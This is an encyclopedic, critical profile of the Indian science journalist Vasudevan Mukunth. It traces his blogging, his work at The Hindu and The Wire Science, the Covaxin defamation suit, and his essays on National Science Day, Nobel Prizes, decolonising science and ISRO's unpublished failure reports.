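# Vasudevan Mukunth: career and writing of an Indian science journalist

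## Education, first blogs and early work at The Hindu, to 2015

Vasudevan Mukunth is an Indian science journalist who writes mostly about physics, research in India and how the press covers both. He trained as a mechanical engineer and then took a second degree in journalism. He has spent most of his career at The Hindu, an English-language daily based in Chennai, and The Wire, a non-profit news site that Siddharth Varadarajan, Sidharth Bhatia and M. K. Venu founded in May 2015. He worked at The Hindu early on, became science editor of The Wire, and later returned to The Hindu.

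### From engineering to the newsroom

An author biography from his years at The Wire lists the two degrees but not the universities or years. He kept a blog called The Copernican while studying journalism. In *The time void* (February 2012), he complained that the Asian College of Journalism (ACJ) in Chennai was teaching students to lay out pages on QuarkXPress 6, a program he thought employers would soon abandon. He had first encountered the program about six months earlier, so he was at the college by the second half of 2011. He also wrote that he hoped to find a job after graduating.

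The main evidence that Mukunth wrote the blog The Copernican is an article The Hindu published on 4 December 2012. The article assessed the Aakash 2, a cheap tablet computer that the Indian government planned to subsidise for students, and ended with a staff e-mail address for "vasudevan.m". The Copernican has almost the same text, under a note in which the blogger says he wrote it. The blog's version looks like an unedited draft. It misspells the tablet's name once, garbles the name of the United Nations Secretary-General and lacks the newspaper's subheadings. Someone copying from the paper would have copied the corrections too. Elsewhere the blogger mentions knowing about internal combustion engines, which fits Mukunth's engineering degree.

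Mukunth joined The Hindu sometime in 2012. In *The fallacy of attaining infinity* (May 2012), he mentioned making many trips that week to the newspaper's office on Mount Road, without giving a reason. By December he had a staff address. He was still writing for the paper in late January 2013, when he referred to himself in print as "this Correspondent", a newspaper convention rather than a job title. His biography does not give his title during this first period or the date he left, and it does not account for the roughly two years before The Wire began.

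In the Aakash article, Mukunth asked whether the tablet, which the government would buy for Rs 2,263 and sell to students for Rs 1,130, was worth even the lower price. The battery lasted four hours, less than a college day. The tablet could connect only over Wi-Fi, so it was poorly suited to rural areas, where mobile phones had spread much further than the internet. Peru, he noted, had spent $225 million on 850,000 laptops for schoolchildren without an appreciable gain in test scores, while change had been rapid in Uruguay, which gave a laptop to every primary-school pupil. A Peruvian official attributed the difference to Uruguayan children using their laptops to reach interactive material online.

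The comparison supports his point about connectivity better than his point about money. Peru paid about $265 a laptop, roughly six times the price of an Aakash 2 at the exchange rate of the time, so India stood to lose much less on each machine. He also gave no figures for Uruguay's improvement. Still, he reasoned clearly from the hardware to its use in the classroom, and he was right to ask what students would do with the device.

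### When the blogging began

Sources give three different starting dates for Mukunth's blogging. According to the biography, he has run a physics blog since 2009. The Copernican has posts from October 2011 onwards, and his present blog carries the line "Online since 2012".

These dates probably differ because they refer to different sites. The Copernican is hosted on Blogger, but many of its posts contain leftover caption codes from WordPress, a rival service, so Mukunth must have written them on another site and moved them. WordPress numbers every draft, revision and picture in a single sequence. A picture from early November 2011 is number 20,580, and one from the end of December 2012 is number 24,766. At that pace, the sequence would have taken more than five years to reach its 2011 level. Imports can inflate these numbers, so they can't establish the year he started, but they do point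 to a blog well older than October 2011. He most likely began blogging around 2009, changed sites at least once, and dates the present one from 2012.

### "Science in India"

The most ambitious of the student posts is *Science in India* (April 2012), in which Mukunth asked what attitude the country takes towards science. He found hardly any. He wrote that research spending in India met with neither broad support nor broad cynicism, whereas China backed science openly and had raised its spending by more than 20% a year since 2000. His figures came from a forecast of world research and development spending for 2011, which put India's share at 3.0%, against 34.0% for the United States, 23.2% for Europe, 12.9% for China and 12.1% for Japan. India's spending was 0.80% of its gross domestic product (GDP) and China's was 1.44%.

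Mukunth called India's 3.0% share of world spending "measly", but that share depends heavily on the size of a country's economy. China's share was 4.3 times India's, but as a share of GDP it spent only 1.8 times as much. The rest of the gap came from China's larger economy. The 0.80% of GDP is therefore the relevant figure for judging attitudes, and it supports him less strongly. He asked why a country that had used science to rise seemed ready to drop it once it had served its purpose, and did not ask for more money.

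He goes on to complain that research institutions ran too few outreach programmes, so someone who had studied science at school and then trained and worked as an engineer had nowhere to meet scientists for the pleasure of it. He also criticises politicians for talking about science mainly when they promised to shut nuclear power plants. He says the government of Tamil Nadu had promoted information-technology parks around Chennai, and the Pallikaranai marsh, where many of the offices stood, had suffered badly. He also says that India had no magazine like *Scientific American*, and that university websites were so out of date that a friend of his had struggled to find doctors working on stem cells. He found scientists hard to reach, and those he did reach would often say little, even about soil sedimentation or plumbing.

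Only some of this, the spending figures and the indifference of politicians, concerns science. The marsh is a failure of planning, and better-supported laboratories would not have saved it. The dead websites and silent scientists are mainly a reporter's difficulties, since scientists can do excellent research and still be bad at answering e-mail. His evidence here was also thin. It came from one friend's search and his own experience, and as a student he had less claim on a scientist's attention than a correspondent of a national newspaper. The lack of outreach falls in between, since it shuts out the public as well as the press.

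Scientists' silence on some subjects also affects people outside newsrooms. Mukunth listed power-plant safety and greenhouse gas emissions among the subjects scientists would not discuss, and people who live near a power plant need those answers more than journalists do. He also wondered whether poor coverage in the past had taught scientists to keep quiet. He left the question open, but if it had, part of the remedy lies with journalists, and new websites would achieve little.

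The post is weakest near its end, where he argued that because science always has one right answer, there is only one way to use it. That conclusion does not follow. Physics can establish how much electricity a reactor will produce, but not whether the people next to it should have to accept the risk. Mukunth had recognised this five months earlier in *The nuclear energy issue* (November 2011), where he called the protests against the Kudankulam nuclear plant in southern Tamil Nadu justified because the plant would affect residents' livelihoods. He also thought environmentalists should challenge the government's pursuit of growth instead of offering solar farms as another way to support it, which is an argument about what energy is for that no measurement could settle.

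### Explaining particle physics

Mukunth had no formal training in particle physics, as he acknowledged in *Leonard Hofstadter vs. Leslie Winkle* (February 2012), a post that used characters from a television comedy to compare two theories of quantum gravity. On 13 December 2011 he watched a live stream from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as the physicist Fabiola Gianotti presented possible signs of the Higgs boson. He paused every few seconds to look up a term, so 20 minutes of talk took him more than an hour. He recalled this in *The learner as far-seer* (February 2012), where he said he had discovered that he liked teaching, and that particle physics needed teachers because people could easily misunderstand it.

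The next day he posted *Understanding accelerator luminosity*, an early attempt at an explainer, an article that teaches one scientific idea from the basics. Explainers later became his main form. He first describes how two beams of protons circulate in separate bunches in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's 27-kilometre ring. He then asks how physicists know whether a machine is doing well, before introducing an equation and explaining each symbol, including the "d" that marks a very small change.

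The physics is less secure. Luminosity measures how intensely the beams meet. Multiplied by the cross-section of a process, which expresses how likely that process is as an area, it gives the number of such events per second:

dN/dt = L × σ

Here N is the number of events, t is time, L is luminosity and σ is the cross-section. Mukunth took σ to be the area that the detector exposes to particles, which made luminosity a property of the detector. He therefore credited CMS, one of the two large detectors on the ring, with an accumulated luminosity of 1 inverse femtobarn and ATLAS, the other, with 50. (An inverse femtobarn is a unit for the total number of collisions per unit area.) The same beams supply both detectors at nearly the same rate, and each had received about 5 inverse femtobarns by the end of 2011. He also speculated about the luminosity of a planned Indian neutrino detector, which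 would have had no colliding beams.

He also wrote that each bunch held 2,808 protons and each beam had 1,000 bunches. In the LHC's design, 2,808 is the number of bunches in a beam, and each bunch holds about 115 billion protons. A reader could have caught this from the post's other figures. Bunches follow one another every 25 nanoseconds, in which time a proton moving at almost the speed of light covers 7.5 metres. The ring therefore has room for about 3,600 bunches, enough for 2,808 with some gaps, whereas 1,000 would leave most of it empty. He then calculated a total by multiplying 2,808 by 40 million crossings a second, which gave 112.32 billion protons. He split these between the two beams, although the product already described one beam. The real number is tens of millions of times larger.

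Other posts from these months contain the same sort of error, with a correct figure attached to the wrong thing. *You shall not pass!* (February 2012) explains well why neutrinos had not outrun light on their way from CERN to Italy. The physicists Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow had calculated that faster-than-light neutrinos would lose energy by creating pairs of particles, and the ICARUS experiment found no sign of this loss. But Mukunth reversed two of their results. The rate of pair creation actually rises with the fifth power of the neutrino's energy, and the rate of energy loss with the sixth.

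The slip changed the conclusion of *Some important calculations and comparisons* (November 2011), which compared solar power with the Kudankulam reactors. Mukunth gave 169 watts as the output of a thousand one-square-metre panels, but a single panel produces roughly that much in strong sun. He estimated that 2 gigawatts of solar power would cost $69 billion, or 26 times as much as the reactors. At his own price for the panels, it would cost $11.7 billion, or between four and five times as much. Neither figure accounts for the panels producing no power at night. Two days earlier he had put the solar investment at about a twentieth of the $69 billion, and he did not mention the difference.

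His newspaper work on the same subjects was better, evidently because he was now asking physicists. For *LHC to re-awaken in 2015 with doubled energy, luminosity* (The Hindu, January 2013), he corresponded with engineers and physicists at CERN about the collider's coming shutdown. He now defined luminosity as the collisions the machine delivers per unit area, which is close to the textbook meaning. He also reported that bunches were meeting every 50 nanoseconds and would do so every 25 by 2015. But he wrongly described the planned peak luminosity as ten times the previous level, when the LHC had already reached about three-quarters of the planned peak in 2012.

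Two weeks later he explained AEgIS, a CERN experiment to measure how gravity acts on antimatter. The plan was to fire a horizontal beam of anti-hydrogen atoms and measure how far it fell. The article describes how physicists make the atoms. They slow down antiprotons, produce short-lived pairs of electrons and anti-electrons, excite the pairs with two lasers, and mix them with the antiprotons, some of which capture an anti-electron. Mukunth dated the discovery of antiparticles to 1959, 27 years late, but he explained the process clearly and in the right order, and his quotations from the experimenters explain why they thought the experiment was worth doing.

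### Scroll.in and Quartz

Mukunth also wrote for Scroll.in, an Indian news site, and Quartz, an American business news site. His biography lists both alongside The Hindu but gives no dates, titles or subjects. Quartz started in September 2012 and Scroll.in in early 2014, so his Scroll.in articles came at least a year after the CERN articles, either shortly before The Wire opened in May 2015 or while he was working there.

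## Building the science section of The Wire, 2015 to 2022

In 2015, before The Wire opened, the Indian news site The News Minute listed science among the subjects it planned to cover, along with politics, foreign policy, development and political economy. Mukunth joined The Wire between May 2015 and mid-2017, probably early in that period. He became the science editor and built the section "from the ground up", according to The Pragati Podcast, a weekly talk show on public policy. In April 2017 The Wire's public editor, who reviewed the site's journalism in a fortnightly column, called consistent science coverage one of the site's distinguishing features.

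In *The Precarious Fate of Science in the Time of Narendra Modi* (February 2022), Mukunth recalled that since 2012 he had tried to make room for science writing wherever he worked. He wanted it free first from the limits of print, then from what senior editors and managers wanted to run.

### Writers, money and a separate site

The Wire started with little money. Varadarajan invested about Rs 6 lakh (600,000 rupees), The News Minute reported, and he and Bhatia hoped to raise Rs 10–12 crore (100–120 million rupees) within six months. In a review of 2019, Mukunth asked the science section's readers for donations and said that even Rs 200 would help a lot.

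Mukunth relied heavily on outside writers. The Wire's *Submission guidelines*, which list him as the science contact, offered a fee for each piece based on its usefulness, length, newsiness and writing, and on the work it took. He estimated that most Indian publishers could afford 5–10 rupees a word, so a 1,000-word article earned Rs 5,000–10,000 however much reporting it took. A fee per piece let him pay more for a short article that had taken weeks, but it left writers less sure what they would earn.

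The guidelines required writers to link to every source and to prefer first-hand ones. For independent comment, writers were to quote scientists working outside the West unless they had a specific reason not to. They were also to speak to women scientists and avoid returning to the same few people. If they described something as big, such as an elephant, they had to give its size.

Scientists, doctors and freelance journalists made up most of the authors on The Wire Science's list of its 25 most-read articles of 2021. About half the articles concerned COVID-19. The virologist Shahid Jameel came first with a piece on the French Nobel laureate Luc Montagnier's false ideas about vaccines. Mukunth appears once, at number 21, with an article on research misconduct at the National Centre for Biological Sciences in Bengaluru. Only two of the 25 dealt with physics or mathematics, the subjects he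 had started out with.

The section moved to its own site on 28 February 2020. Mukunth gave that date as The Wire Science's birthday, but he was already using the name in 2019, so he must have meant the separate site. Its five departments were the sciences, health, environment, aerospace and education. The Wire Science grew from the middle of 2020, and in 2021 it hired Banjot Kaur to cover health and Aathira Perinchery to cover the environment. Report for the World, a programme that supports journalists in local newsrooms, lists Perinchery as The Wire's environment reporter, so it probably helped to pay for her post. Mukunth wrote that the expansion gave him more work and less time to think about anything else.

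### What Indian science journalism lacked

Mukunth appeared on episode 89 of The Pragati Podcast with Nandita Jayaraj, a co-founder of The Life of Science, which profiles women scientists in India. The host, Pavan Srinath, started from the premise that great science needs great journalism and that India had too little of it. Mukunth had written about the shortage in 2017, in a guest essay for a German website on science communication.

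Mukunth's *The Politics, Business and Publishers of Indian Science Journalism* opens with The Wire offering its articles to a popular news aggregator, which took the political coverage and refused the science. The little science the aggregator did carry had to be cool or novel. Mukunth first blamed the news business. Indian newspapers were moving from print to the web, but their readers had too little money for the subscriptions and paywalls that Western publishers used. He also blamed nationalism, since politicians and their supporters wanted stories that glorified Indian achievements and had little patience with criticism of them.

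A reporter who got past these obstacles would still face slow officials, scientists who saw no need to talk, and readers who mostly did not want science or got it from foreign publications. Editors readily bought pieces on health, ecology, climate change or space engineering. Fewer wanted astronomy, materials science or solid-state physics, which fits how little physics appears in the 2021 list.

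Mukunth's argument about demand has a gap, because one aggregator's preferences are weak evidence of what readers would choose. By his own figures, Hindi newspapers sold 76 million copies in 2006 and English ones 34 million, yet he found almost no science writing in Indian languages. Publishers who print no science in Hindi cannot know whether Hindi readers want it. He probably also overstated the lack of such writing. Journalists from the Tamil daily *Dinamalar* and the Bengali *Anandabazar* discussed their science coverage at a workshop in Chennai in August 2018, and Mukunth praised *Dinamalar*'s coverage in his review of 2019.

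That workshop also produced a better explanation for scientists' silence, which he had complained about since his student days. According to IndiaBioscience's *Communicating science in a changing India* (2018), journalists there said that young researchers were often willing to talk but that their supervisors or directors rarely allowed it. Shubashree Desikan of The Hindu had written repeatedly to institutions for figures on sexual harassment and received almost no replies. If directors are the obstacle, persuading individual scientists that publicity is worthwhile will achieve little. By 2022 Mukunth too was describing a rift between younger scientists and senior administrators.

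Jayaraj asked at the workshop about the under-representation of minorities among journalists themselves. The Wire Science made some effort to address this when it advertised for a sub-editor, encouraging applications from minorities, Dalits and Adivasis (groups at the bottom of or outside the caste hierarchy) and the "other backward classes", an official category of disadvantaged castes. It asked for applicants who could read scientific papers but made a background in science or engineering optional.

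Some of the difficulty lay with the journalism, though Mukunth attributed low readership mainly to publishers, politics and the public. The Wire's public editor, a self-described "arts-and-literature type", admired the section for "going against the flow" but could not follow much of it. She asked for more popular pieces, tied to current affairs or to the lives of researchers, and cited the Life of Science profiles, which The Wire supported, as a model. She left Mukunth to work out how to do this.

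Mukunth made a similar point to scientists at the workshop. The biochemist D. Balasubramanian had proposed telling science from pseudoscience by falsifiability, meaning whether any observation could prove a theory wrong. Mukunth did not dispute the test, but replied that people who had never encountered the idea would not grasp it intuitively, so scientists would have to work at explaining it.

### From experiments to politics

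At the start of 2019, The Wire Science turned towards what Mukunth called issues of science and society. He wanted journalists to examine how researchers, administrators, doctors and conservationists behaved, as well as what they discovered, because taxpayers fund much research and its results belong to everyone. He wrote in his review of the year that the simplest way to begin was to put the scientist back into the science.

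He was encouraged that quite a few of the year's most-read stories were of the new kind, though most were not. The most-read stories included articles on government pressure on laboratories to do applied research and on NASA briefly suspending some work with the Indian space agency after India tested an anti-satellite weapon. But he listed five popular stories from each department without giving readership figures. The list shows that stories of the new kind could find readers, but not whether the change of emphasis gained or lost readers overall.

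His defence of the change was less careful. He denied that it meant giving up the ideal of objectivity, but in the same sentence he said that nationalist politics had made objectivity outmoded. A journalist who believes that will have trouble justifying fact-checking, which he considered an increasingly important part of the job. His 2017 essay gives the example of a politician claiming that ancient Indians flew aeroplanes to Venus. Rebutting that claim depends on its being false whatever anyone's politics. Journalists can report on who pays for research and who benefits from it without giving up objectivity.

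The same difficulty appears in *Five Reflections on National Science Day* (February 2019). Mukunth described how supporters of the government defended dubious claims: one person forwarded the claim, another found an obscure paper and expert to back it, and a third mocked the critics' lack of expertise. He proposed that everyone question everything, even if this brought down the ivory towers of well-meaning experts. But the people forwarding the claims were already questioning experts. Readers also need a way to decide which experts deserve trust, and he did not offer one.

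National Science Day, 28 February, marks the physicist C. V. Raman's discovery of an effect in the scattering of light. In *The Problem With India's National Science Day* (February 2020), Mukunth and the science journalist Aashima Dogra argued that India should preferably retire the day, or at least observe others too. They objected to singling out one man's prize-winning discovery, and compared Raman with the astrophysicist Meghnad Saha, who came from a poorer family of lower caste. In 1917 the *Astrophysical Journal* would print Saha's paper only if he paid part of the cost. He could not afford to, so he published it in a Calcutta University journal that hardly anyone read.

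That year's official theme was "Women in Science", and their evidence was strongest on that subject. In the 1930s Raman, as director of the Indian Institute of Science, had refused to admit Kamala Bhagvat because she was a woman. She fought the decision and eventually got in, but remembered the experience as a great insult.

Mukunth and Dogra were less convincing when they suggested that having a science day confines public interest in science to that day. They wanted to retire the day, which was also the date on which The Wire Science's own site opened, but they had no evidence that institutions would do more during the rest of the year without it. They conceded that it may have taught city schoolchildren something, and they proposed ten other special days, which would be open to the same objection. Their practical suggestions don't depend on this argument. They suggested that research institutes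 run weekend sessions for pupils from nearby schools, an idea they took from Madhusudhan Raman, and that the government translate books and pay scientific workers on time. These would address the lack of outreach that Mukunth had complained about in 2012.

### The Covaxin lawsuit

In February 2022 Bharat Biotech, the maker of the COVID-19 vaccine Covaxin, sued The Wire's publisher, its three founding editors, Mukunth and eight journalists and contributors for defamation over the section's pandemic coverage. It sought Rs 100 crore (1 billion rupees). Newslaundry (2022) reported that the contributors included an epidemiologist, a pharmaceutical professional and a PhD student. A district court in Telangana ordered The Wire to take down 14 articles and, according to the legal news site Bar and Bench, to publish nothing further that defamed the company or Covaxin.

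The judge believed that false articles would make people more hesitant to take vaccines, Newslaundry reported, citing another legal news site. This concern is serious if the articles were false, but the court had heard only the company's side. Venu, Bhatia and Varadarajan (2022) wrote that they had received no notice of the case, had learned of the order from the press and would challenge it. The company's lawyer refused to give Newslaundry a copy of the suit, so readers could not tell which statements Bharat Biotech disputed. The Wire Science then replaced at least one article with a notice of the injunction, so the public could no longer judge it.

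In the section's second most-read article of 2021, part of its Covaxin coverage, the journalist Priyanka Pulla explained that antibody levels after vaccination are not the same as efficacy. Antibodies show that the immune system has responded, but to measure efficacy, researchers have to compare how many vaccinated and unvaccinated people fall ill. The coverage mattered because a reader who confused the two could take an early laboratory result as proof of protection.

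That same week, on National Science Day, Mukunth published *The Precarious Fate of Science*, which was about a more general pressure on science reporters and did not mention the suit. He wrote that laboratories had closed themselves off, that the authorities had threatened scientists for signing letters of protest, and that people now casually accused journalists of taking bribes. When one of his peers praised a Wire report on a retracted paper, an anonymous commenter replied that an institute must have paid for the praise. Mukunth said such accusations brought him to the verge of tears.

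He had also lost faith in the common practice of reporting a dubious claim first and checking it in a separate article. Inventing a false claim takes far less effort than refuting it for an audience of the same size, and by the time a correction appears, journalists are covering other stories. This implies that the check belongs in the first report, or that some claims should not be reported at all.

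For years he had looked for a single explanation for the government's treatment of science, considering in turn pseudoscience, the revival of ancient glories and the wish for another Nobel Prize. He now concluded that the government improvised and mainly wanted to stay in power, so it was pointless to petition it to fund basic research or listen to experts. That doesn't follow, because a government that mainly wants to stay in power has a reason to respond when enough voters want something. If he was right about the government, scientists and journalists should address the public, as he was already doing, and petitions may work once the public supports them.

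### Last articles and departure

In his final months at The Wire, Mukunth mixed explainers with commentary. He wrote about the 2022 Nobel Prizes in medicine, physics and chemistry despite his objections to the attention such prizes receive. In another article he argued that Delhi's absence from a list of the ten Asian cities with the worst air was not an improvement. Delhi could drop off such a list without its air getting cleaner if the air in other cities got worse.

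In *Could ‘Shaking’ the Morbi Bridge Have Caused It to Collapse?*, Mukunth examined why a suspension bridge in the western state of Gujarat had fallen at the end of October 2022, killing more than 140 people. He considered simple structural damage, such as a fracture or a failed joint that set off further failures. He also discussed two dangers for poorly designed suspension bridges, resonance and aeroelastic flutter. In resonance, people push at the rhythm at which the bridge naturally swings, so each push makes the swing larger. In aeroelastic flutter, the wind and the bridge's movement reinforce each other. He said that the cause was not yet clear and that knowing exactly how the bridge came down could reveal it.

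Engineers disagreed about the cause at the time. One told ENR, a construction trade magazine, that people on the bridge had caused resonance, and thought the cables looked new. But an engineer quoted in *Main Suspension Cable Failure Likely Cause of Morbi Bridge Disaster* saw rust in a close-up of the broken main cable and estimated that about two-thirds of its core had snapped before the bridge reopened. The photograph is better evidence than a general impression of the cables, and it supports the first of Mukunth's possibilities. Shaking may still have contributed, since a corroded cable might break under a load that a sound one could bear. Mukunth was right not to choose a cause within days of the collapse.

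The Wire Science's author page for Mukunth lists 417 articles, an average of about one a week if he began in 2015. The most recent is the Morbi article, so he left The Wire no earlier than the end of October 2022.

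## Return to The Hindu and his writing on how Indian science works

Mukunth was writing for The Hindu again by 10 January 2023, when it published his explainer on open access, the movement to make research papers free to read. The Wire had published his article on the Morbi bridge about ten weeks earlier, so he most likely changed jobs around the turn of the year. In later blog posts, he mentions his work for The Hindu but not his title. Prasad Ravindranath was the paper's science editor until some time before March 2026, so Mukunth probably did not return as science editor, his title at The Wire.

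Some of his essays for the paper have dealt with the politics of science and engineering. In 2025 the prime minister's office put the new Chenab railway bridge, in Jammu and Kashmir, on its Independence Day invitations, and Mukunth responded with an essay on the political ideas embedded in engineering. In *My political views* (January 2026), he summarised its argument that the Indian middle class had long treated engineering purely as a way to rise in society, and that the right had come to admire engineers for doing as they were told. He was partly describing himself, since as an engineering student in 2007 he had considered himself right-wing after repeatedly hearing that the state was slow and that private innovation deserved to be rewarded.

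### Prizes and the people they leave out

In December 2025 the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared that year's Nobel Prize in economics, gave his prize lecture in Stockholm. In *The Past and Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2025) argued that progress depends partly on rewarding the small group of people who produce new ideas. Universities offer them tenure and named chairs, and beyond these there is a hierarchy of honours with the Nobel Prize at the top. He thought these rewards were small compared with what society gets in return.

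Mukunth replied the same month in *Mokyr hearts Nobel Prizes*. He argued that a prize motivates people but also settles who gets the credit. Laboratory managers, technicians, instrument makers, graduate students and maintenance staff all contribute to a discovery, and the state often buys the equipment. But the prize goes to one or a few people, and the public learns to think of the discovery as theirs. He added that prizes draw researchers towards problems that a few people can solve first and easily show they have solved.

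Both men could be right, since a prize can motivate scientists and still misrepresent how they did the work. Mukunth also noted Mokyr's worry that institutions adapt too slowly to new technology. If so, he argued, rewarding an elite is easier than getting institutions to adapt, and prizes may even distract from that task. He gave no example of such a distraction, and Mokyr himself had raised the problem of institutions in a Nobel lecture.

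Mukunth offers better evidence against the lone genius in another post, *That humans quest for cosmic dawn* (January 2026). He cites a 1922 article by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, who described 148 major inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz both arrived at calculus, so mathematics would have had it without Newton. But this evidence does little to show the importance of technicians, because Leibniz, who could have replaced Newton, was also a leading mathematician.

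Mukunth drew a further objection to prestige from the sociologist Gita Chadha, whose 2020 talk on scientific genius he revisited in *Joel Mokyr, Gita Chadha, Lawrence Krauss, Joseph Vijay* (December 2025). He had asked her how to separate scholarship from the scholar, and she answered that people should examine how a scholar's social position affects the work. Mukunth concluded that eminence, and the grants it attracts, give universities a reason to excuse harm. This is a stronger complaint than unfair credit because it concerns people whom misplaced prestige can injure. It also applies to C. V. Raman, whose Nobel Prize has helped keep his exclusion of women from the Indian Institute of Science in the background.

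### The National Science Day op-ed

Mukunth brought these ideas together in an op-ed in The Hindu on 26 February 2026, two days before National Science Day. He argued that to decolonise science, or free it from hierarchies and habits of thought left by colonial rule, India must also "de-Nobelise" it and stop measuring it by prizes and individual geniuses. He had made part of this case in The Wire Science in 2019, writing that India had come to celebrate the Nobel Prize itself on Science Day. The prime minister's message for the 2026 event illustrates Mukunth's point. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *PM reaffirms resolve to harness science and technology for national development* (2026), Narendra Modi praised Raman's discovery for putting Indian research "firmly on the global map".

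The op-ed used three words to show how institutions decide what deserves recognition. SuperKalam's *Decolonising and de-Nobelising science*, a summary for candidates in India's civil service examination, sets them out:

- *Jugaad* is an improvised solution that makes do with limited resources. People admire it as frugal innovation, but the word can also cover up compromise or corruption.
- *Poromboke* is a Tamil term for land that nobody owns privately and that is available for public use. Many people now take it to mean wasteland, to the cost of the communities that depend on it.
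- "Laboratory" suggests a large, elite research centre, although most people encounter science in a small one, such as the diagnostic centre that tests their blood.

*Decolonising the Public Imagination*, a second summary, by the examination coaching company DICS, adds that the Day favours "world-class discoveries" over achievements such as improvements in maternal health. Maternal health is a good example because thousands of nurses and field workers can reduce deaths in childbirth without any of them making a discovery, so none of them would qualify for a prize for discoveries.

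Mukunth no longer asked the government to abolish National Science Day, as he had preferred in 2019 and 2020. He proposed an annual discussion of what counts as science that would include technicians, field staff, nurses, lab attendants and data collectors. This went further than The Wire's *India Doesn’t Need a National Science Day of This Kind* (February 2022), which suggested honouring only scientists, either other individuals or a different group every year.

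The experience of women in Indian science suggests that official recognition alone does little to change who gets funded or hired. Women in science were the Day's theme in 2020 and again in 2026, when the science minister called them "catalysts" of national development, according to the Department of Science and Technology's *Women in Science are Catalysts of "Viksit Bharat"* (2026). Yet a 2026 column published by IndiaBioscience describes a system that still fails to keep women scientists, and attributes this to the design of institutions. Mukunth wanted more than a theme chosen by a ministry, which is a weak kind of credit, but an annual discussion doesn't directly determine who gets hired either.

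Credit would matter more if the people who award jobs and grants had to consider it. A technician named on a paper can show it to the next employer, and a funder can require applicants to budget for permanent technical staff. Mukunth came close to this argument when he wrote that institutions sort labour into "celebrated and hidden". He proposed public discussion as the remedy, though his own diagnosis called for changes to the rules of hiring and funding.

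The chemist Vivek Polshettiwar, of the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research in Mumbai, did ask for changes to those rules, but for the opposite purpose. In *Why Indian science fails to produce Nobel laureates* (2025), he called for transparent hiring, merit-based funding and public research spending of at least 3% of gross domestic product, so that India could again make Nobel-level discoveries. His proposals would affect careers more directly than a reformed Science Day, but they depend on how committees judge merit. If committees go by famous papers and prizes, merit-based funding will favour people who already have them, which is the problem Mukunth described.

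Prizes are also useful because they draw more public attention than a discussion of hidden labour is likely to. In Scientific American's *A bright light in the dark* (2026), a visitor to Stockholm described the award ceremony as something like a national holiday, with crowds in the street hoping to glimpse the laureates. Mukunth knew the value of this attention, having covered the Nobel Prizes at The Wire despite his objections. Journalists can use the interest in a winner to explain who else did the work, without requiring anyone to give up the prize.

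### Zero and the politics of decolonising

The three words in the op-ed came from *Decolonial Keywords*, a collection of 30 chapters edited by the anthropologists Renny Thomas and Sasanka Perera. Mukunth reviewed it on his blog on National Science Day, in *‘Decolonial Keywords’ (2026)*. His main example was "shunya", usually equated with zero, which people celebrate as India's gift to mathematics. In her chapter, the political theorist Prathama Banerjee traces the word to a Buddhist idea of emptiness, which includes the absence of any permanent self. Caste depends on people having a fixed identity, so the idea could be used to criticise it. In Mukunth's account, this criticism was discarded when the number was adopted into modern mathematics.

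The example shows how national pride can oversimplify an idea, but it doesn't support his larger claim that the book exposes the universalism of scientists as a "hoax". The arithmetic of zero is the same whatever the word once meant, and Buddhists did not lose their concept when mathematicians adopted the term. The change wasn't colonial either, since the Indian astronomer Brahmagupta wrote down rules for calculating with zero in the seventh century, more than a thousand years before British rule.

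Mukunth was more careful about traditional knowledge of the environment. The book has a chapter on the *igu*, the shaman of the Idu Mishmi people in Arunachal Pradesh, in whose world rivers and spirits help maintain nature. He wrote that people can learn from this understanding of a local environment without abandoning the scientific method. That seems right, because a community's observations of a river can be accurate and useful whether or not the spirits exist.

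He also warned that "decolonialising science" had often become a "Trojan horse" for right-wing nativism in India, with supporters recasting myths as ancient quantum physics or surgery. He praised the book for trying to avoid this. One contributor, Harshana Rambukwella, separates the anti-colonial origins of *chinthanaya*, a Sinhala term for indigenous thought, from its use by Sri Lankan nationalists, who pushed some medical professionals to promote a "divine syrup" as a cure during the COVID-19 pandemic. The case suggests a practical test that Mukunth could have stated outright, which is to check whether the syrup cures patients, even if people disagree about whose knowledge has gone unrecognised.

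The political theorist Aditya Nigam (2025) supports the warning, writing that India's ruling party and its allies routinely use the language of decolonisation and define "Indian" in upper-caste terms. He also raises a difficulty that Mukunth did not address. From the late 19th century, intellectuals from the castes treated as untouchable found British rule and modern ideas of equality liberating, so they saw some of what came with colonial rule as worth keeping.

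Mukunth had already explained why nationalists who reject the West keep borrowing its standards. In *To be Indian is to set records* (January 2026), he argued that people who present the elephant-headed god Ganesha as proof of ancient plastic surgery are judging Indian heritage by modern Western science and setting a record in retrospect. A writer in Firstpost shared his impatience with such boasting but argued that, because modern science is a Western creation, Indians should lose their awe of Western scientists and compete with them by the same rules. This gives researchers a clearer goal than de-Nobelising does, but the reward is still Western recognition, from which the technician gains nothing.

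### Failure reports

In *Science in India* (2012), Mukunth complained that scientists would not talk to him. He made a more specific demand in *Normalising deviance* in January 2026, asking the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) to publish what it learned from failed launches. Its Polar Satellite Launch Vehicle (PSLV) had failed on two consecutive missions, C61 and C62. ISRO had not yet released the investigating committee's report on the first failure, and had said only that it had begun "a detailed analysis" of the second.

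The title comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who used "normalisation of deviance" to describe how engineers come to accept small departures from safe practice because nothing bad happened last time. NASA engineers knew for years that foam was breaking off the space shuttle's fuel tank and hitting the spacecraft. They studied the problem among themselves and decided it was not a safety risk. In 2003 foam damage destroyed the shuttle Columbia. Mukunth feared that ISRO's experts could similarly persuade themselves that a recurring fault in the PSLV's third stage was manageable.

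He gave several reasons for publication. Outside experts can challenge assumptions that insiders share, and members of parliament can ask about the pressures that let quality slip. Public reports also give young engineers in India and elsewhere a permanent, searchable archive of mistakes to learn from. He also suggested that engineers may be less willing to report a faulty part if they expect their superiors to hush up a failure to protect the prime minister's image. His Chenab essay is relevant here, because an engineer who has learned to do as he is told is less likely to stop a bad launch.

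His historical comparison only partly supports him. The Soviet Union's N1 moon rocket failed on all four of its launches, which Mukunth blamed on secrecy and political pressure. But the Soviets also never test-fired the complete first stage on the ground, so secrecy was not the only problem. NASA investigated the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger in public, and engineers around the world still study the findings, yet it lost Columbia 17 years later after normalising deviance again. Mukunth acknowledged that the reforms had been incomplete, but the case weakens his claim that NASA would probably have avoided the second disaster if it had shown its internal reports to outsiders, because a published report can't help much if nobody outside the agency has the power to stop a launch.

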